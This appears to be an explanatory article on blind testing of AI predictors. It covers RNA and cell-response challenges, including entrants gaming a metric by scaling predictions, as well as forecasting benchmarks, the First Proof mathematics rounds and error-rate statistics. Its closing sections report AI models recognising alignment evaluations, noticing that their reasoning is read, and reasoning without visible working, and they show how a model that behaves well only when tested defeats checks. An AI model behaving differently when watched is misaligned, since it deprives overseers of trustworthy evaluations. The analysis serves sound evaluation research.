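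With only ten shared targets, the differences between Vfold and the three best programs were generally not statistically significant. The programs may be as good as the experts, but the test was too small to show this. One target, a giant RNA from the GOLLD family, affected the comparison a good deal. Vfold scored 0.373 on it because its template library did not include the RNA's recently published relatives, while several Kaggle programs found a relative automatically and scored above 0.8. If Vfold had also scored 0.8, its average would have been 0.55.

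All three leaders did significantly better than AlphaFold3 over the 20 targets. The organisers ran AlphaFold3 with only one random seed, so more runs might have narrowed the gap.

### A competition in finding templates

The two best teams relied on templates, although recent deep learning programs for RNA had largely stopped using them. The winning program searched the PDB for structures that might resemble the target and adapted them. For targets where it did not use templates, it used a deep learning program. When the organisers later ran it with templates alone, its average score rose from about 0.58 to 0.59.

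Templates did well partly because nearly every target had one. For 19 of the 20 final targets, the PDB already held a structure with the same overall fold, compared with 19 of 34 RNA targets in CASP16 and 3 of 12 in CASP15. None of the programs reached the average for the closest available structure, shown in the last row of the table. A program that always found and copied that structure would have won easily, though no entrant could have done quite that, because the organisers used the experimental answer to identify the closest match. Still, the competition mainly tested how well programs find and adapt known structures. Lee and colleagues caution that the advantage of templates may not carry over to RNAs without known relatives. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on that challenge's future, Miao (2026) proposes separate categories for template-based predictions and predictions made from scratch.

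After the competition, Lee and colleagues combined ideas from several teams in a new program, RNAPro, which averaged 0.648 on the final targets. They acknowledge that RNAPro needs a new blind test because those structures were no longer hidden. Another combined program scored 0.630, but an automated search had developed it using scores on the same 20 targets. The search had in effect used the final test set as a leaderboard, so the set was no longer an independent test of that program.

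### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025 to test programs that predict how a cell reacts when one of its genes is turned down. Researchers can measure such reactions with Perturb-seq, in which they use the gene-editing system CRISPR to reduce a chosen gene's activity without cutting the DNA, then count the RNA molecules that each of thousands of genes produces in individual cells. A reliable program, or "virtual cell", could replace some of these experiments and help researchers choose which genes a drug should act on.

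Arc produced the data itself, so it did not depend on other laboratories finishing suitable experiments. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells, roughly 1,000 for each gene. It had chosen the genes after a pilot screen so that some would have dramatic effects and others subtle ones. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), entrants received the results for 150 genes, the leaderboard used 50, and the final test used the remaining 100, which Arc would name about a week before the deadline.

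Three measures made up the score:

| Measure | What earns a good score |
|---|---|
| Differential expression score (DES) | Naming the genes whose activity really rises or falls |
| Perturbation discrimination score (PDS) | Predicting a response closer to the true result for the right gene than to the results for other genes |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Small errors in the predicted activity of all genes |

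Arc expressed each measure as an improvement over a simple baseline that predicted the average response. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and over 300 made a final submission. BioMap Research won the $100,000 first prize with a combination of deep learning and conventional statistics. Its team said that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on DES and MAE. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a simple model from 1970 led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. Arc concluded that the programs had improved on PDS and DES but did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures.

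### Raising the score without better biology

Entrants discovered a weakness in PDS during the competition. It measured the distance between two responses by adding up the absolute differences for each gene. Suppose that turning down gene X changes the activity of three other genes by +4, +4 and −4 units, and turning down gene Y changes them by +1, 0 and 0. A program that tends to predict small changes gives +1, +1 and −1 for X. An entrant then multiplies that prediction by ten.

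| Prediction for X | Distance from the true result for X | Distance from the true result for Y | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Y |
| +10, +10, −10 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 10 + 10 = 29 | X |

The second prediction is twice as far from the truth, but PDS rates it higher because it is now closer to X's result than to Y's. The reason is simple algebra. If pᵢ is the predicted change in gene i, tᵢ the true change and s a multiplier large enough to make every predicted change bigger than the true one, the distance is

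s Σ|pᵢ| − Σ sign(pᵢ) tᵢ

The first sum is the same whichever true result the scorer compares the prediction with, so only the second can affect the ranking. The second sum depends on whether the predicted changes go in the right direction, not on their predicted size.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed this behaviour in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*. They also competed as Team Outlier and came third. They used the training data to choose a factor for its effect on PDS, and their program multiplied all its predictions by that factor.

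MAE should have discouraged this, since inflating a prediction increases its errors. But almost every program already did worse than the baseline on MAE, and the scoring rules did not penalise a team for falling further below it, so a team could ignore MAE. The runner-up, Xi Peng of Sichuan University, noticed that PDS carried about twice the weight of DES in the final score and designed his entry around that. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, a blog post by claudiachu99, describes an attempt that improved its DES but not its PDS, and so scored 5.3 overall, below the 5.8 of a simpler approach.

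Arc is fairly relaxed about the sensitivity to scale, which it says "isn't a bug per se" and reflects the geometry of data with thousands of dimensions. It adds that PDS mainly rewards getting the pattern of changes right, and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on DES. The example partly supports this view, because the cautious prediction did have the right pattern and multiplying it made its PDS reflect that. But a researcher who used the inflated prediction would expect effects more than twice as large as the real ones. gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reports a worse problem from the live leaderboard, where certain transformations applied to random data sometimes scored higher than the best models, so the score cannot have been measuring knowledge of cells in those cases.

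None of this required anyone to see the hidden measurements. Keeping the answers secret stops entrants from copying them, but it does not ensure that the score measures what the organisers intended. The usual defences against leaderboard probing don't help either. A separate final test exposes gains from probing because they disappear on new questions, but multiplying predictions by ten works just as well on the final test as on the public one. The Ladder would also report that gain as a real improvement.

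Arc thought it unfair to change the scoring drastically mid-competition, so it added a second $100,000 award, the Generalist Prize. It took the 50 final entries with the highest original scores, ranked them on each of seven measures, including the original three, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won. A trick that suits one measure is less likely to produce a good average rank across seven. But an accurate program that had not been tuned to PDS might have missed the top 50, because Arc selected them by the original score.

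### The 2026 challenge

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". Arc used six measures for the second challenge. The scoring software's PyPI page, *cell eval2*, lists a version of PDS based on the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true responses. Multiplying a whole prediction by ten does not change that angle, so it no longer improves the PDS score. Another measure checks the predicted size of the changes. The software scales each measure so that 0 matches the average-response baseline and 1 matches a repeat of the experiment.

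Arc also made the task harder. It provided no training set and asked for predictions in six kinds of human cell, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test. Entrants received measurements of these cells in their normal state and a list of genes to turn down, but no examples of how the cells responded. They could train on any other data, including their own unpublished experiments, so a company that had already turned down the same genes in the same cells would roughly know the answers. There is no public sign that any of the leading teams had done this.

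Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced in November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won Arc's virtual cell competition, and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of similar experiments. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), Illumina scored 0.4399, and the next six teams scored between about 0.315 and 0.335. Second place went to FlowState, two independent researchers with no laboratory, who combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. On Arc's scale, even the winning score was less than halfway from the baseline to the score for a repeat of the experiment.

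The leading teams worked much as the RNA winners had. They started from what happened when researchers turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the result to the new cell. Public data from one common cell line covered 277 of the 300 genes, and data from two others covered 298. Arc found that the programs adjusted too little. The ten best leaderboard programs predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between different cells, while the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the programs did not yet add much to looking up the measurement from another cell line. The programs did worst on a brain cancer line in which turning down a gene typically affected 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final cell lines.

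Scores on the leaderboard and in the final test agreed well across 638 teams, but less well among the leaders, where FlowState rose from fifth to second. Some of the remaining differences in score may have little to do with biology. Entrants had to submit predictions for individual cells, and Arc found that changing how a program generated those cells, while keeping the average response the same, could move the score by 0.004, which is more than the gap of about 0.002 between third and fourth place.

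The winning program also predicted far too many effects. In the leaderboard cells, turning down a gene significantly changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, while Illumina's program typically predicted about 500. One of the six measures divides the number of genes on both the predicted and true lists by the number on either. Even if Illumina's 500 included all of 44 real ones, that fraction would be below 9%, so its lead probably came from the other measures. A biologist who followed up the predicted effects in the laboratory would find at least nine in ten false.

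## Blind tests of general-purpose AI models: forecasts and unpublished proofs

General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained on so much of the internet that their training data may include the answer to almost any published question. A blind test therefore needs questions whose answers are not yet online. Organisers have used questions about events that had not yet happened and problems whose proofs mathematicians had not yet published.

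### ForecastBench

Since 2024, ForecastBench has asked AI systems to estimate the probability of future events. Its organisers release new questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions, half from each of two sources:

| Source | How a question arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and forecasting sites | People are already betting on it or forecasting it | Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030? |
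| Public databases | Software fills in a template with the latest figures | Will the Philippines have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average? |

AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *ForecastBench* is too little time to answer them all by hand. The database questions cover dates from a week to ten years ahead, and software looks up the results every night.

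ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If an event has probability p, the expected score is

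p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p.

A question about Mars in 2030 may have no outcome for years. Until it has one, the organisers score the forecast against the crowd's latest forecast on the site the question came from. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a model's is 10%, the model's provisional score is the squared difference, 0.05² = 0.0025, although nobody yet knows which forecast is better. A model that matches the crowd's forecast gets a perfect score of 0 until the real outcome replaces the crowd's forecast.

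### What an average Brier score hides

The score gives little weight to rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 events that each have a 50% chance and 50 that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 0.5 on all the others, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the 5% rate for the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the rest, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, even if the rare events are disasters.

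An entrant who wants to finish first also has a reason to gamble. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election that two parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 to each and scores 0.25. A gambler picks one party and gives 0.9 to every outcome that would follow from its victory, scoring 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses, or 0.41 on average. But if several entrants gamble on different parties, one of them will probably top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess cannot decide the result.

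ForecastBench entrants also join at different times and answer different questions, so the organisers adjust each score for question difficulty. For market questions, they judge difficulty by how well the market itself did. For database questions, they use a statistical model that jointly estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill.

### Models against expert forecasters

The human standard on ForecastBench is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

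*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reports that several systems had already become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It trailed the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%, so the evidence that they had caught up was weaker.

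The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and none of the new systems answered the same questions as they did. The organisers have to compare the two groups through a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions, and the comparison becomes less reliable as the chain grows. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects for this reason to claims that AI systems have matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment runs the superforecasters and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

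The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI programs (bots) the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
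|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that chance would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. But only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading a separate Metaculus contest, open to everyone, on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had doubted a year earlier that models could compete. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human teams.

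It is less clear how much of this ability is the models' own. ForecastBench gives entrants in its open category the market's forecast from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. The model gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions and typically differed from it by half a percentage point across the whole set. Copying is sensible because markets are accurate, but it provides little evidence of how the model would do on a question that has no market.

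*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' scores with what they would have scored by copying the market price they were given. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026, 442 did worse than that price. None clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. On these questions, "as good as a superforecaster" therefore means roughly "as good as the market". ForecastBench also has a category in which models get no market forecasts or other tools, which gives a better idea of what a model can work out alone.

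### Why tests on past events leak

ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main leaderboard. Developers who want quicker results often test a model on past events and try to restrict it to information from before each event. Paleka and colleagues show that this restriction is hard to enforce.

A researcher's choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been known by 2025. A model that identifies the date of the test can deduce "no" without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible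 answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

Researchers also write questions from old news reports, but newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the answer can sometimes be guessed from the question itself. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple programs that looked for such clues answered more than 80% of the questions in that set correctly.

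Search engines cause further leaks. A site may update a page without changing its date, or show current headlines beside an old article. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they found a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

Search results can leak information about later events even if the old pages are unchanged, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology high in the results, although few people outside the field had heard of it before the COVID-19 pandemic. A model given those results could infer that something important had happened there. Removing pages that mention later events does not fix this and can introduce bias. If an author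 made a wrong prediction and later corrected it on the same page, the filter removes the page, along with the misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have seen.

A model's training cutoff is also an unreliable boundary. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the limit of GPT-4o's knowledge, and the model's normal response was that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date. They acknowledge that the answer might have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not add newer facts to the model's standing instructions.

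Paleka and colleagues show that a good score on past events has several possible explanations, only one of which is forecasting skill, but they do not show that these leaks produced any particular claim of success.

### First Proof: research questions with encrypted answers

Mathematics can supply new questions without a wait for the answers, because mathematicians prove many small results months before publishing them. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), a group of eleven mathematicians, posted ten such questions online with encrypted solutions. They encrypted the solutions on 5 February 2026 and released them on 13 February, which gave the public about a week to try the questions. CASP entrants commit to their answers in advance. In *First Proof* the organisers also committed to theirs, so they could not revise a solution after seeing what the AI systems had produced.

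The questions came from fields as different as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, for example, asked whether a certain inequality always holds when one combines two polynomials in a particular way. Most of the questions were steps in larger projects, and many were too minor to publish on their own.

The authors first tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best public models of the time. By their account, the best attempts were correct only on questions 9 and 10. Other attempts solved an easier problem than the one set. For example, Lauren Williams of Harvard had asked for a random process with certain long-run behaviour and had ruled out building the desired result into its rules, but the models used a standard method that builds it in.

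Keeping the solutions secret did not remove every trace of them from the literature:

| Question | What was already public |
|---|---|
| 1 | A short sketch of the proof on the author's own website, which ChatGPT cited as if it were a full proof |
| 9 | A closely related theorem that the author had published in 2024 |
| 10 | The main idea of the AI solution, in an older paper that the author had not known about |

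On question 10, the AI solution was faster than the method of Tamara Kolda, who set the question. She planned to use parts of the solution in her own work, and found the older paper containing its idea only when she searched for it afterwards. Finding and applying a forgotten result is valuable to a mathematician, but it is a different skill from inventing one, and keeping the answer secret does not by itself show which skill the AI used.

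According to Harvard, AI systems solved at least six of the ten questions between them during the week. The organisers had set no rules for taking part and did no formal grading, so it was hard to tell how much people had helped the systems. OpenAI acknowledged that people had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

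### Running the test and judging the proofs

For the next round, in June 2026, the organisers themselves ran the AI systems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each of four systems 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human help. Three of the four were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution.

The organisers gave the solutions animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to conceal which system had written them. Two or three specialists from a pool of 30 then judged each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A proof with a gap failed unless the referees would trust an expert in the field to fill it without checking the repair themselves.

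One problem shows why the referees could not simply compare the answers with a key. Suppose that each shareholder in a company votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. For which values of p is there always at least a probability p that the yes voters own at least a fraction p of the company, however unequal their holdings? With p = 0.4 and three equal shareholders, at least two have to vote yes, and the probability of that is

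3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

This is less than 0.4, so the claim fails for p = 0.4. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the claim only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, did not find the connection that the mathematicians' proof relied on. But it disproved the claim for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another series of values. All three referees recommended minor revisions, whereas a program comparing this solution with the organisers' answer would probably have rejected it.

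For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. One system's new approach to a problem about random processes impressed the referees. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz of Brown University about a relative of the Möbius strip (a band with a half twist). All three adapted his published proof of a similar theorem. Two did not cite the paper, although they reused even the letters he had used to label his diagrams. Schwartz had said in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. As with the drug-like molecules in CASP16, a close analogue of the secret answer was already public.

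The organisers also screened the problems with strong AI models. They discarded two candidates after AI models found results in the literature that led quickly to the answer, and the screening models had solved none of the ten problems that remained. The final score therefore probably understates how often AI could solve the small problems that come up in research. The eight-page limit on the human proofs has the opposite effect, because it excludes most major theorems.

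### The October 2026 round

The latest round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, each with one attempt at every problem. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
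| GPT-6 Astra | itself, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. In its announcement of the results, First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Each solved two more problems than in June, for less money. The problems were new and there was no fixed baseline, so the gain may partly reflect easier problems. A harness does not always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone. With ten problems and one attempt at each, luck could account for some of that difference.

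Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer. If a wrong proof always scored −1 and a right one 1, a system should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above 50%. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so the answers Siege gave were no more reliable than Astra's. A user who cannot check a proof needs a system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, but ten problems are too few to show whether any of the five systems does this.

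The referees judged citations separately. They found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

First Proof needs new problems for every round, because a test on the old ones is no longer blind once their answers are published. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a later run of another system on the October problems, in which a language model compared the results with the published answers. This takes little time or effort, but it does not check the proofs. Other tests save effort by taking problems from recent papers, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes. Their answers are new but already public, so a model with web access could look them up.

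### Proofs that software can check

Referees are the main bottleneck. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of First Proof's founders, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The referees reported that the AI proofs tended to spell out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

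Proof-checking software can remove much of this work. In the language Lean, a person or a model writes the statement and the proof precisely enough for a small program to check every step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI system used Lean to settle 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Checking these proofs did not require a secret solution for comparison, and none existed. First Proof hides its solutions to prevent copying, but this is unnecessary for open problems because they have no published proof to copy.

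Lean's checks also remain reliable under repeated guessing, which can expose a leaderboard's hidden answers. A proof that passes is correct even if the model submitted a million failed proofs first.

The software checks only the statement it receives, however, which may not be the one the mathematician meant. Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, for example, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula with a subtraction can mean something different than it does on paper. A model could prove an easier statement, much as the early models did with Williams's question, and the software would accept it. Someone who understands the problem has to compare the two statements, or write the formal one before the model starts, but this takes far less work than refereeing the proof.

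OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed results cover roughly 9% of them. Readers need that rate as well as the successes to judge how the model is likely to do on the next problem.

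### What forecasts and proofs can test

A single forecast, unlike a proof, can seldom be judged right or wrong on its own. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been the best anyone could make. Comparing forecasters therefore requires many questions. Suppose one forecaster says 0.8 for a series of unrelated events whose real probability is 0.7, and another correctly says 0.7. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck typically shifts the difference on each question by about 0.09. It would take about 340 questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Related events, such as the results of a single election, would require more.

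Forecasting tests can include so many questions because software can write them and no expert has to judge the answers once the outcome is known. First Proof needs a mathematician to solve each problem first and two or three more to judge every solution, so its rounds have only ten problems. But its organisers published the October results nine days after testing ended, while some ForecastBench questions will not have an answer until the 2030s.

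If a forecast influences the event it predicts, the outcome is no longer independent of the forecaster. Proofs avoid this problem because no answer can change whether a theorem is true. However, forecasting covers wars, prices and epidemics, where mathematical proof is not possible.

The questions that matter most to decision-makers are often conditional, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If the party loses, nobody finds out what would have happened had it won, so the forecast for that case can't be scored.

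## What a blind track record says about an untested answer

People consult an oracle about unsettled questions, so when they need the answer they have no true result to score it against. They can, however, check the oracle's record on other questions. A good record in blind tests is direct evidence that the oracle is usually right on the kind of question tested, but it supports the claim that the oracle is right this time only with further assumptions.

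### Usually right and right this time

Suppose a program judges whether compounds bind to a protein, and blind tests show that it correctly classifies 95% of binders and 95% of non-binders. A chemist runs it on 10,000 compounds, of which 100 bind, a rate not far from those in CACHE. The program flags 95 of the binders and 495 of the 9,900 non-binders. A flagged compound therefore has only a 16% chance of binding, even though the program classifies 95% of the compounds correctly.

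An average can also hide large differences between easy and hard questions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that even the best single-protein models in CASP16 scored below 90 on GDT_TS for 21 evaluation units, 18 of which came from targets of at least 500 residues. One of the other three was an NMR structure, and predictions almost always match NMR structures less well, for reasons nobody fully understands. Someone with a protein of 900 residues should therefore expect a less accurate model than the CASP average suggests.

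The user can narrow the comparison further, for example to large viral proteins, or only those without a template. Each step makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases to judge by. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. No past question is exactly like the new one, so the user has to decide which differences matter.

### What a run of correct answers rules out

Suppose an oracle answers n questions drawn at random from a large collection and gets them all right. If its error rate on the whole collection is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce a perfect run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

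(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If 100 out of 100 answers are correct, the error rate is probably below about 3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. One mistake would raise that limit to about 4.7%.

The same reasoning gives the chance of missing a fault. If an oracle answers 5% of questions falsely, 60 random checks will find no false answers with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 checks are usually enough to expose a fault that common. But if the oracle answers only one question in 1,000 falsely, the same number of checks will find no false answers 94% of the time.

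Detecting rare faults takes far larger tests than blind challenges can offer. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to one in 1,000, a program would have to give about 3,000 correct answers in a row. CASP16 had 101 targets, so that would take about 30 rounds of the same size, or 60 years. Even a program that got every fold right on the 54 single-protein units in the organisers' count could have an error rate of up to 5.4%. The real limit would be somewhat higher, because units cut from the same protein are not independent tests.

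A limit on the error rate does not show which answers are wrong. Someone who asks an oracle with a 3% error rate 1,000 questions will get about 30 wrong answers and won't know which they are. This matters a great deal to someone who will act on one answer without checking it, though it may not matter to a chemist who plans to test all the promising compounds anyway.

Both calculations assume that any question the user might ask had the same chance of appearing in the test. If this is false, adding more test questions of the same kind makes the estimated error rate more precise for that kind of question without improving the estimate for the questions the user might ask.

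### Questions too hard to test

A blind test can include only questions that somebody can answer. CASP's targets are proteins that a laboratory managed to produce and measure, and First Proof used theorems that mathematicians had already proved. An oracle would be most valuable for questions that people cannot answer, and those are probably harder on average.

Suppose people could check 80% of a user's questions, and the oracle gets 2% of these wrong. It gets 30% of the remaining questions wrong. A blind test will show an error rate of about 2%, while the rate over all the user's questions is

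0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

Nearly four-fifths of the errors are in answers that no test could have covered.

Some untested questions may not have an answer of the expected type. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that many parts of proteins, and probably the vast majority of RNA molecules, have no strongly preferred shape, at least until they bind a partner. A laboratory that has grown a good crystal knows that most of its molecule settles into a definite shape, but a user who takes a sequence straight from a genome doesn't know this. The program returns coordinates whether or not the molecule has a definite shape.

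However, questions that are hard for people are not always hard for a program. Crystallographers failed for a decade to solve the structure of the receptor T1100 because its crystals were erratic, which had no bearing on how hard its shape was to predict. A test can also be harder than ordinary use, as CASP17 was because its targets were chosen to be difficult.

Testers can roughly gauge the problem by sorting their questions by difficulty, for example by how closely a target resembles known structures. If errors become much more common towards the hard end, the average score is a poor guide to questions harder than those tested. If they don't, that is encouraging, but the trend could still change beyond the hardest question in the test. Testers can also record answers to open questions and wait for them to be settled, as CAFA does, although people will probably settle the easier ones first.

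### Oracles that recognise a test

A protein structure program processes a CASP target like any other sequence, but a general-purpose AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then answer differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee such systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

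Suppose an oracle normally answers 5% of questions falsely, but answers truthfully whenever it recognises a test.

| Share of test questions recognised | False answers in the test | Chance that 60 checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 74% |
| All | None | 100% |

If the oracle recognises 90% of tests, the tester needs about 600 checks to learn as much as 60 unrecognised ones would show. If the oracle recognises every test, no number of checks will reveal the problem.

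AISI's 96% covers only tests, so it does not belong in the first column. A model that suspected a test in 96% of ordinary conversations as well could not tell them apart from tests. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, it would behave well almost everywhere. The danger depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than during ordinary conversations.

Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that in each of six publicly downloadable models, a pattern of internal activity separated test questions from real users' conversations better than chance, with an AUC above 0.7 at the model's best layer. The real conversations came from a different source than the tests, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in topic or style. At least 93.9%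 of each model's responses gave no sign that the model recognized a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which responses would.

Testers therefore cannot assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that take about six minutes.

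### How much awareness changes behaviour

The evidence on whether models act on this awareness is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did substantially better when told the test's correct purpose and substantially worse when told an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

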